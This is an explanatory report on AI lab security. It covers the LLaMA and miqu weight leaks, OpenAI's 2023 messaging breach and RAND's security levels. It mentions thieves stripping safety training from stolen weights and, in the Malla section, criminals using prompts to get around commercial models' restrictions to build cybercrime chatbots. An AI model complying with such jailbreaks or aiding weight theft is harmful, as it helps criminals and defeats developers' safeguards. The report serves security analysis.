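# What four security incidents at AI developers show about ordinary lab security

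## How a security failure at an AI developer turns into harm

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have trained models, knowledge of how to train them, customer data and credentials for their own computers, all of which other people want. Between 2023 and 2025, four of these companies lost control of some of this. In March 2023, copies of LLaMA, a language model Meta had shared only with approved researchers, spread across the internet. The same year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In January 2024, a model called "miqu" appeared online, and the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek left a database open to the internet.

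Nobody has reported that any of the four incidents led to severe harm, meaning mass casualties, major damage to infrastructure or a comparable disaster. Embarrassment, lost revenue and exposed personal data do not count as severe harm. A security failure that does not lead to severe harm, for whatever reason, is a contained incident.

People can disagree about why the harm stayed limited. One explanation is that the developers' protections and response worked. Another is that what got out could not do much harm in anyone's hands. Each may be partly right, and the balance may differ between incidents, but they lead to opposite expectations about more dangerous models. If good protection kept the damage small, similar protection might do so again, but if the leaked material was too weak to hurt many people, the same failure with a stronger model could cause much more harm.

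### What a developer guards

A developer's most concentrated asset is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled weights out for protection because one file holds the result of all the spending on training. The computing alone cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and may be able to infer it from the weights. The only remaining expense is running the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately.

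In a talk on data-centre security, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) pointed out that a thief can also strip out the safety training a model received before release. The defender's main advantage is that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice or block.

Algorithmic insights are the know-how used to build and improve AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category new model designs, better ways of preparing training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and techniques that make a finished model faster or more capable. This knowledge is held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable pieces are short enough for someone to let slip in conversation at a party. It is valuable because it saves computing power. Between 2012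 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of algorithmic improvements.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Using the insight requires chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without these can still sell the insight to someone who has them.

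Developers also hold user data and access keys. A thief could use customers' conversations and account details to commit fraud or blackmail, or to spy on particular people. This would harm those people, though not severely in the sense above. Access keys are the passwords and digital tokens that let a person or program into a system, so the danger of a stolen key depends on what it gives access to. RAND lists the use of exposed credentials among the ways an attacker could work towards obtaining a model's weights. A company can cancel a key once it learns of the leak, but it cannot retrieve a file copied to thousands of hard drives or make a rival's engineers forget an idea.

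### Four steps from entry to harm

The same four steps describe all of these cases:

1. Entry. Somebody gets past a barrier, or finds none. A hacker uses a stolen password, a person with permission makes a copy, a company leaves a server open by mistake.
2. Asset reached. The intruder gets hold of weights, insights, user data or keys.
3. Spread or use. The intruder publishes the asset, sells it, runs it or builds on it.
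4. Harm. Somebody does damage with it that would not otherwise have happened.

Entry and reach are separate steps because many break-ins never get the attacker to anything valuable. RAND made the same distinction when it asked experts to rate 38 kinds of attack. RAND counted an attack as successful only if the attack brought the attacker closer to the weights, so running code on a company device without gaining useful permissions there did not count.

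A security failure can stop short of harm at any of these points. A defender can refuse the login, keep the valuable files on a separate system, notice the copying or cancel the key. The intruder may also hold back. Someone who finds an open database may report it instead of emptying it, and a thief may keep a secret for private advantage instead of posting it. Or they may lack the means to use what they take, since a training recipe is of little use to someone without a data centre.

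The asset may also be too weak to do much harm. Even if thousands of people have a copy, and some of them have bad intentions, they may be able to do little more with it than with tools they could get lawfully. The harm a leak adds beyond what those tools allow is its marginal harm, which is close to zero for a weak asset.

All of these endings involve a breach without a disaster, but they are very different as evidence. An ending supports the security explanation only if the defender broke the chain. If the chain ended because the asset was too weak to cause a disaster, it ended at the last step, after every protection had failed.

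### Ordinary security on RAND's scale

Ordinary security means the protections a well-run technology company uses against common criminals and careless staff, without special measures against intelligence services. RAND's five security levels make this definition more exact. RAND drew them up after interviewing about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the attackers that a system should probably withstand and lists the minimum measures.

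| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access control for sensitive files, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Industry best practice throughout, weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that hinder copying of weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
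| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Ordinary security is closest to SL2, which RAND describes as mostly applying the fundamentals and current best practice everywhere. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. That gap matters for the LLaMA and miqu leaks, which both began with people who had permission to hold the files.

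SL3 could count as ordinary security, but only on a generous reading. It covers attacks by insiders and organised crime but not by the intelligence services of capable states, and RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to twelve months. SL4 goes beyond ordinary security because it requires a developer to stop trusting general-purpose hardware at critical points and to hire people with experience of fighting intelligence agencies.

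SL5 is even further off. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker it must withstand as roughly 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 with their draft standard.

The scale measures how well a company protects weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for insights, and a company may rate high on one and low on the other. A rating for weights is therefore little evidence of how well a company protects its messages or customer database, where the incidents at OpenAI and DeepSeek occurred.

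### Where the leading developers stand

The available ratings are judgements, most of them by outsiders. On 30 May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, while a few advanced ones were perhaps starting on SL4 and some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators and security specialists, but offered this as a personal estimate and noted that no such ratings were public. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated statement by the group, rates no individual company but says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and, on the default path, will probably still fall short when AI systems begin to automate AI research.

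*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, puts the leading companies broadly at security level 3 (SL3), with some SL4 measures. Its main example is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had reported that it allows only approved programs to run and limits how fast data can leave its network. Anthropic applied that limit in the network, whereas SL4 calls for applying it in hardware.

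The newest estimate comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). OpenAI replied that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026). Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026).

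That objection has some force, because an outside assessor can miss defences that a company keeps quiet, though the assessor can also miss holes. But Anthropic itself said in an August 2026 risk report, which Faisal also describes, that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that string together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer met the standard of protecting against them. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, although RAND's typical example is a disgruntled employee and not a trained agent, so the admission fits a rating of "at or just below SL3" fairly well.

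Together, the estimates suggest that the leading companies moved from the top of SL2 to roughly SL3 between May 2025 and December 2026. The four incidents happened earlier, so if they are evidence that some level of security is enough, that level is probably SL2 or lower.

### The argument that ordinary security is enough

Someone who looks at the four incidents and feels reassured is relying on something like this:

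1. Leading AI developers have had security breaches.
2. None of those breaches led to severe harm.
3. Harm stayed limited because the developers' security worked.
4. The assets that developers hold in future will be like those of the past, both in how much damage they could do and in the attackers they attract.
5. So ordinary security is enough for advanced AI.

This argument is a reconstruction, and the people whose views are closest to it each hold only part of it. Premise 1 is generally accepted. RAND's 2024 study cites the LLaMA and Mistral leaks at the start as a reason for stronger protection. Premise 2 relies on there being no reports that contradict it.

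Premise 3 is the security explanation. *Closing the AI Security Gap* takes the opposite view, treating the OpenAI intrusion and several later lapses at Anthropic as signs of poor security. The conclusion could hold without premise 3, but it would then depend entirely on premise 4. If the leaked assets were harmless and future ones will be equally harmless, ordinary security is enough, because a failure would do little harm.

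Premise 4 already looks doubtful. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, but the developers were no longer treating their newest models like earlier ones.

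Some of the experts RAND interviewed came closest to openly defending the conclusion. They held that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including states, but they were judging which measures stop which attackers, not drawing a lesson from past leaks. Other experts in the same study held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

A company can also act as if the conclusion were true. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, reports that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo attributes such weak commitments partly to competition, since a company that invests heavily in security will fall behind rivals that do not. A company may therefore plan to stop at SL2 because it thinks doing more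 would put it behind its rivals, whatever its staff believe about the danger.

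## Weights copied by people allowed to hold them: LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's "miqu" in 2024

Meta had sent copies of LLaMA's weights to outsiders, and Mistral had done the same with miqu. In each case someone on the receiving end appears to have passed a copy on, without any need to break into either company. A company that sends out copies gives up the SL2 measure of keeping weights only on servers and relies on the recipients instead.

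### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Under Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would decide case by case whether to give access to applicants from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial research laboratories. Meta wanted to reach researchers who could not afford to train such models. Its licence allowed research but not commercial use, partly to prevent misuse.

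Meta gave approved applicants a link to download the complete weights to their own computers. The first two steps, entry and reaching the asset, therefore happened with Meta's permission. After the download, Meta could neither see nor control what recipients did with the files.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer quoted in The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), compared the files with the official ones and found that they matched. The link spread quickly, and someone proposed adding it to Meta's own research page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available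 online* (2023).

The most detailed account of the next few days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who published an interview under the username shawwn (2023). Presser started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the leaker's download link, apparently included by accident. The link still worked, delivering LLaMA directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second, and Presser publicized it.

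Meta shut off its own link within two hours, but it could not shut off copies hosted elsewhere. Presser, who already had the files, spent the next 90 minutes copying them to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, then changed a download script to fetch them from there. The announcement of the new copy drew more than 140,000 views, and Presser assumed that thousands of people used it.

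People who had the files still needed some technical skill to set LLaMA up, and the model lacked the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. But the second-smallest version ran on a single professional chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

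Early users complained that LLaMA wrote badly. Presser traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model's choice of words too random and did nothing to stop it repeating itself. Presser found that different settings brought the output close to that of OpenAI's GPT-3, and was explaining this to a journalist by 6 March, three days after the torrent appeared.

### Why a leak was likely

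Meta (2023) later counted more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. The number it approved is less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, wrote that thousands of people had access and that at least one of them was very likely to want to leak the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the files, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* recipients leaks them is then 1 − 0.999^*N*, which is about 10% for 100 recipients, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Vetting can lower the risk per person, but a leak still becomes likely if the list of recipients grows long enough.

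The leaker may not have meant any harm. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that many people in technology think it unjust for companies to hoard such models, and that many are also annoyed that they can't play with them. They thought it possible, but less likely, that someone on 4chan leaked the weights for fun. A background check that looks for criminals or spies would probably miss people with any of these motives.

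Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers send questions to the model from outside. In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading members of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked the company whether it had considered this. A developer that runs the model itself can watch how people use it and cut off their access. But some research needs the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples were finding out whether a language model builds an internal picture of the world and studying certain questions about bias and safety.

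So Meta accepted a high chance of a leak in exchange for more research. Whether that was reasonable depends mostly on how much damage a leaked copy could do, and the senators complained that Meta appeared not to have assessed this properly before the release. A Meta spokesperson defended the release strategy in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023), saying that it balanced responsibility and openness even though some people had tried to get around the approval process.

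### What the takedown requests achieved

Meta also asked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to remove copies. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, posted a public notice, *Legal issue(s)*, on one of the affected pages and invited the page's owner and Meta to comment. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository on Presser's account. Meta argued that most or all of other users' copies of the repository also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories.

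Removing so many pages did not affect the torrent or the files that people had already saved. The removals could also be temporary. Under GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice*, a user who objects gets the content back within 10 to 14 days unless the company that complained has gone to court.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) used LLaMA as its example of access limits that are hard to enforce. Even if a developer gets the sites that distribute a model to stop downloads, users can keep passing copies directly to each other. The takedowns probably made LLaMA somewhat harder to find for people who would not bother with a torrent, but someone planning a crime would have been willing to use one.

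Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, was worried about something similar. He told CyberScoop that the model had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

### What people expected to happen

After the leak, cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to prepare for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", The Verge reported. Phishing is posing as someone a person trusts to trick them into giving away passwords or money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that because nobody knew everything these models could do, having more of them in circulation raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability in one that was already widespread.

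Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. They feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators argued that a company can correct a model on its own servers when people abuse it, but a model anyone can download will always be available to criminals.

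Some AI specialists thought this was overblown. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, agreed that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but told VentureBeat in June 2023 that he did not consider the risk unacceptable, because the largest commercial models were bigger and more capable. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter and now ran the AI company Together, was confident that spammers would not use LLaMA or any other language model, because they had much cheaper ways of writing spam.

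Narayanan and Kapoor also expected little harm, but they proposed a way to find out. Models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and they knew of no documented malicious use except in one research study. They did not count students who cheat or people who publish error-filled articles online, because those people want to save time or make money, not hurt the reader. They explained the lack of documented misuse by arguing that writing the text had never been the hard part of spam or disinformation, since spammers, for example, have more trouble finding the few people who will fall for it.

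The leak could test this. If there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months, they wrote, people should rethink how large the risk was. In an update they added a comparison with ChatGPT, which criminals were already trying to use to write malware. If open models enabled more of this than ChatGPT did, that would count against releasing them. The comparison matters because it addresses marginal harm, which a count of crimes committed with LLaMA would not show.

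### What people did with LLaMA

After three months, Blumenthal and Hawley could point only to mild uses of LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, the dating app. Researchers at Stanford had built a chatbot called Alpaca from it and taken it offline shortly afterwards because it gave false information and troubling answers. People who unknowingly chatted with a machine on Tinder had some reason to feel cheated, but neither case was close to the fraud and malware the senators had in mind.

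*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. It examined 198 chatbots that people had set up for cybercrime in 2023 on two public hosting platforms, and identified the model behind each one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered 174 of them, versions of Anthropic's Claude powered 16, and GPT-4 powered six. Only two used Pygmalion-13B, a descendant of LLaMA. Pygmalion's makers could have started from either an approved or a leaked copy of LLaMA, so the leak accounts for at most two of the 198 chatbots.

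Lin and colleagues also examined services that criminals sold on underground markets. They identified the model behind seven of these, and none was the first LLaMA. Six used OpenAI models, and the seventh used a modified version of Llama 2, which Meta had published openly.

When Lin and colleagues compared the models without filters on malware and phishing tasks, two older OpenAI models did better than Pygmalion-13B. They then looked for real-world traces of the paid services by comparing the services' output with 71 phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing webpages that people had reported. They found no match, but acknowledged that their prompts and the public collections were limited.

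By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, this is fairly good evidence that the leak added little to cybercrime in 2023. Criminals who wanted a language model mostly chose a commercial one and used prompts to get around its restrictions. But the sample is somewhat biased toward that result, because all 198 projects were on public platforms, which made commercial models easy to use. A careful criminal running a private copy of LLaMA on a rented computer would not have appeared in the sample.

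Ladish's prediction came true in a different form. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by April 2025 language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in its dataset and about 14% of the emails in which criminals try to trick a business into paying them. Prakash was therefore wrong that spammers would not bother with language models, but the idea that writing was never the difficult part held up better. The attackers seem to have used AI mainly to polish their emails and produce several versions of the same message, which is not quite the personalised approach Ladish had in mind.

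It is also hard to blame LLaMA for any of this, because by 2025 spammers could choose from many models, both commercial and free. AI's 51% share of spam also does not mean that the total grew, since spammers may have sent the same amount with better grammar. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, sees no cause for concern in AI-written spam as long as it remains text.

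Matt Salganik, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapoor, objected at the time that malicious use of a language model may be harder to spot than careless use. A student who hands in a machine-written essay gets caught fairly often, while a fraudster works hard to stay hidden. Biologists who count wild animals face a similar problem, so they give more weight to each sighting of a species that is hard to spot. If Salganik is right, we can infer less about malicious use than about careless use from a lack of reports.

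The reply, published with their post, was that this was possible in theory but implausible. Software that detects machine-written text often misjudges a single message, but it can estimate the share of such text in a large collection quite well. A criminal who took enough trouble to fool it might find it easier to write the messages by hand.

That reply was largely right about bulk email, since Hao and colleagues later made this kind of estimate. It works less well for LLaMA, because detecting that a machine wrote an email does not reveal which model was used, and a developer cannot watch what people do with a copy on their own computers. It also does not help with rare, targeted crimes, which leave no large collection of text to analyse. The absence of reports is therefore decent evidence against a wave of LLaMA spam, but weak evidence against quiet misuse by a few skilled people.

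Narayanan and Kapoor still considered the question open in 2024, a year after the leak and well past the "few months" of the original test. That year, they and their co-authors surveyed seven kinds of misuse that people feared from openly available models, from disinformation to biological weapons. They found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk, and that there was too little research to say how large it was. The original test had lowered the estimate for spam and ordinary cybercrime but left the risk of other misuse unresolved.

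### How Llama 2 made the leaked copy obsolete

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent appeared, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, and this time offered the weights to anyone, free for research and commercial use. The release included versions trained for conversation. People made more than 150,000 download requests in about a week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023).

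After Meta released Llama 2 in July, people had little reason to look for the leaked files. Llama 2 was newer, it came with permission to build products, and Microsoft and Amazon offered it on their cloud services. Presser had guessed in March that people would have their own version of ChatGPT within two years at most, and Meta gave them something similar four months later.

Llama 2 was also just as available to people with bad intentions. *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (Axios, 2023) noted that Meta's rules forbade using it to break the law or to harass, mislead or defraud anyone. A criminal could ignore those rules once the files were on their own computer, and someone who wanted to avoid the safety training in the chat versions could start from the base version instead.

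The leak therefore did most of its marginal harm between March and July 2023, and perhaps over an even shorter period. By early June, a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better than LLaMA, so he told VentureBeat that it would have made little difference to the spread of language models whether Meta had released LLaMA.

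People can easily mistake later misuse of Meta's models for a result of the leak. The best-known case is ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work that Chinese researchers, some from institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, described in June 2024. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024) and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, both say it was built on Llama 2 13B. If that is correct, the researchers used a model that Meta had given away, and better security at Meta would not have stopped them.

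The leak may have encouraged Meta to publish Llama 2, but the public record does not establish whether it did. In its announcement, Meta did not mention the leak and cited demand for the first model and the company's long history of open research. If the leak did influence the decision, it was also partly responsible for some of what people later did with Llama 2, both good and bad.

Meta made the leak unimportant by publishing a better model, Llama 2. This was not a security response, and a developer can only do it if it considers the new model safe enough for everyone to have. If the model had been dangerous, publishing it would have made things much worse.

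### How Mistral's model got out

The leaked model, miqu, was a retrained version of Llama 2. Mistral wanted to start working with a few selected customers quickly, so it began the retraining as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster. It finished the main part of the training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B. Some customers received copies of the retrained model before Mistral had a better one to offer.

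On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face under the name "miqu-1-70b". An anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to them on 4chan the same day. The public did not know at first what the model was. Some people noticed that it used the same instruction format as Mistral's models and guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Others suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company was known for releasing models with little announcement.

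Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was the company's. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The first two steps were therefore much the same as with LLaMA: the customer had permission to hold the weights, and the employee apparently had access to them through the customer.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that someone had shortened the numbers in the weights to save memory, so that the model would fit on cheaper computers. A quantised model usually loses some quality. Users soon converted the files back into the longer format, which makes a model easier to train further but cannot restore the detail that quantisation removed. Several people in the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution* (2024) therefore begged Mistral to publish the original weights.

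Even so, the compressed copy matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published openly, in most of the informal tests that users ran in the first few days. In some, it beat Mistral Medium, whose weights the company had not published. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* (2024) reported that it came second only to GPT-4 in one benchmark. VentureBeat described its score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, as approaching GPT-4's. A good score on one narrow test doesn't show that the model was nearly as capable as GPT-4, but Mistral had clearly lost control of a model that people wanted.

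Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the files to come down. Users were delighted, and one called it the funniest request of its kind. The Decoder found no sign that Mistral planned to have the model removed. The company may have judged that a takedown would fail, as Meta's had, and would hurt its goodwill with users. Mistral also had less to lose than the test scores suggested, since Mensch called the leaked model old and said the company had made good progress since training it.

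### What a watermark can and cannot do

Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked but did not say how. A developer can watermark weights by making tiny changes to some of the numbers in a secret pattern, or by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, the developer can tell which customer a leaked copy came from.

This may be how Mistral knew within days that the source was a customer's employee, though Mensch did not say so. A mark of this kind usually identifies the company that received the copy, not the person who leaked it. To find that person, someone would still have to check who at the company had opened or copied the files, or the employee would have to admit it.

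The LLaMA torrent also contained a cruder identifying mark, the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by looking for that link in its list of approved users. Meta refused to answer questions from The Verge about the origin of the leak. The leaker could have deleted the link in seconds if they had noticed it. A mark inside the weights is much harder to find and remove because it is part of the model.

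But a watermark does not prevent anyone from copying or running the model, and Miqu worked just as well as it would have without one. A watermark also cannot show who has downloaded the model since the leak, because every later copy carries the same mark. And people can try to damage the mark by altering the weights. Users on Hugging Face wondered whether quantisation had erased Mistral's. One of them thought that Mistral had distributed the model already quantised, in which case the company could have added the mark after quantising it.

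A watermark might discourage leaks, but only if recipients know about it and expect to be penalized if someone traces a copy to them. VentureBeat and The Decoder report no penalty for the employee or the customer and no misuse of the model, but both were writing within days of the leak, too early for either to be clear. Mensch's friendly public reply was unlikely to deter another employee from leaking a model.

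### Why the leaks did so little harm

Both leaks reached the third step, spread and use, and neither company reversed that. If the leaks had limited effects, it must be because the spread and use led to little harm, the last step.

Some evidence about LLaMA fits the weak-asset explanation, at least for the ordinary cybercrime that researchers have measured. Criminals had commercial models that worked better, and within months everyone had free ones that were as good or better. Running LLaMA also required skill and hardware, but this deterred only the less determined.

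Miqu would have given criminals some advantage, but probably not a large one, because it was only somewhat better than models anyone could already download. These included Llama 2, from which Mistral had made miqu, and Mixtral, which was not far behind in the tests. This conclusion is less certain than the one about LLaMA because it relies more on comparing miqu with the alternatives. Nobody seems to have studied what people did with miqu in the way that Lin and colleagues studied criminal chatbots.

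One small point supports the security explanation. Mistral's customers had only an old, compressed model, so the employee could not leak the original weights or the company's newest work. Withholding the best version from outsiders protected Mistral, although Mensch's account suggests the company did not intend it as a protection, since it had used Llama 2 to get started quickly. Meta had no such protection because it gave approved researchers all four sizes of LLaMA in full.

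If either model had been dangerous, its developer would have needed to stop the first copy from leaving. Meta took two hours to respond to the link, which is quick by most standards, but Presser needed only 90 minutes to make that response irrelevant.

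## An intruder in OpenAI's internal messages, 2023

The LLaMA and miqu leaks began with people who had permission to hold the weights. At OpenAI, an outsider got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took information about the design of its technology. The New York Times first reported the breach on 4 July 2024. The fullest reprint is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

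### What the intruder reached

The Times relied on two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive. They said the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. If they are right, the hacker got algorithmic insights but not model weights.

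OpenAI has confirmed some of this. A spokesperson said the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had told its board and employees in 2023, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). OpenAI also said the hacker was a private individual without government ties and the incident had not affected any source code repositories (Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024)).

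The statement about source code is narrower than the anonymous sources' claim that the hacker never reached the model systems, because a developer can keep its code and weights in different places. A photo caption in Fox Business attributes the broader claim to OpenAI, but the article itself attributes it to the Times. The claim that matters most therefore rests mainly on two people whose names and positions are unknown.

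Neither OpenAI nor the two sources have publicly explained how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted, how the company noticed or which technology the stolen details concerned. GPT-4 had reportedly finished its main training in 2022, so employees could have been discussing it on the forum, but that is a guess.

### Why OpenAI kept it quiet

OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at an all-staff meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. According to the two sources, they decided not to tell the public because the hacker had not stolen any information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since they took the hacker for a private person who had "no known ties" to any other country's government. OpenAI did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

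The first reason explains why customers did not need a warning, but it has no bearing on how much damage the stolen details could do. The second is weaker than it sounds, because "no known ties" may only mean that nobody found any, and even a hacker acting alone could have sold the details to a company or a government. The FBI might have been able to learn more about who the hacker was and where the information went.

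Keeping quiet also meant that other developers could not learn from the incident and had no reason to check their own messaging systems for the same weakness.

The news made some OpenAI employees worry that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology. They also questioned how seriously the company took security, the Times reported, and the incident exposed disagreements among staff about the risks of AI.

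### The dispute over Aschenbrenner's memo

The best-known internal critic was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. That June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview in which he asked Aschenbrenner what had happened.

Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo in 2023 that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members.

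He said that within days it was clear the company's leaders were very unhappy about this, and he received a formal warning. He also said someone from human resources told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. When OpenAI later fired him, it allegedly told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than given another warning.

OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner said the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He argued that the company had already published a similar timeline, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says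 he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also noted. But *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cited a report by The Information that the alleged leak was to journalists.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. A month later, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised. She said those concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

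Bourgeois added that OpenAI had dealt with the forum intrusion, and told the board about it, before Aschenbrenner joined the company. This is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's account that the incident happened while he worked there, a few weeks after he wrote the memo. The Times assumed that he meant the forum intrusion. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a shorter reprint, leaves out Bourgeois's remark about the dates, so its readers would not notice the conflict.

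Aschenbrenner never named the incident in the interview. A footnote to Patel's transcript says only that an earlier version linked to the wrong incident. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aschenbrenner joined the superalignment team when it was new, which fits OpenAI's dates fairly well. If those dates are right, he was probably describing a second incident, later in 2023, that nobody has identified publicly. He or OpenAI may also have gotten the order of events wrong.

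The reason for the firing would not show how good OpenAI's security was. Aschenbrenner said that leaders kept telling him security was their top priority but did not act that way when basic measures required serious money or trade-offs. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT" and was still working to understand the risks and become more resilient. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI had invested for years but still spent too little.

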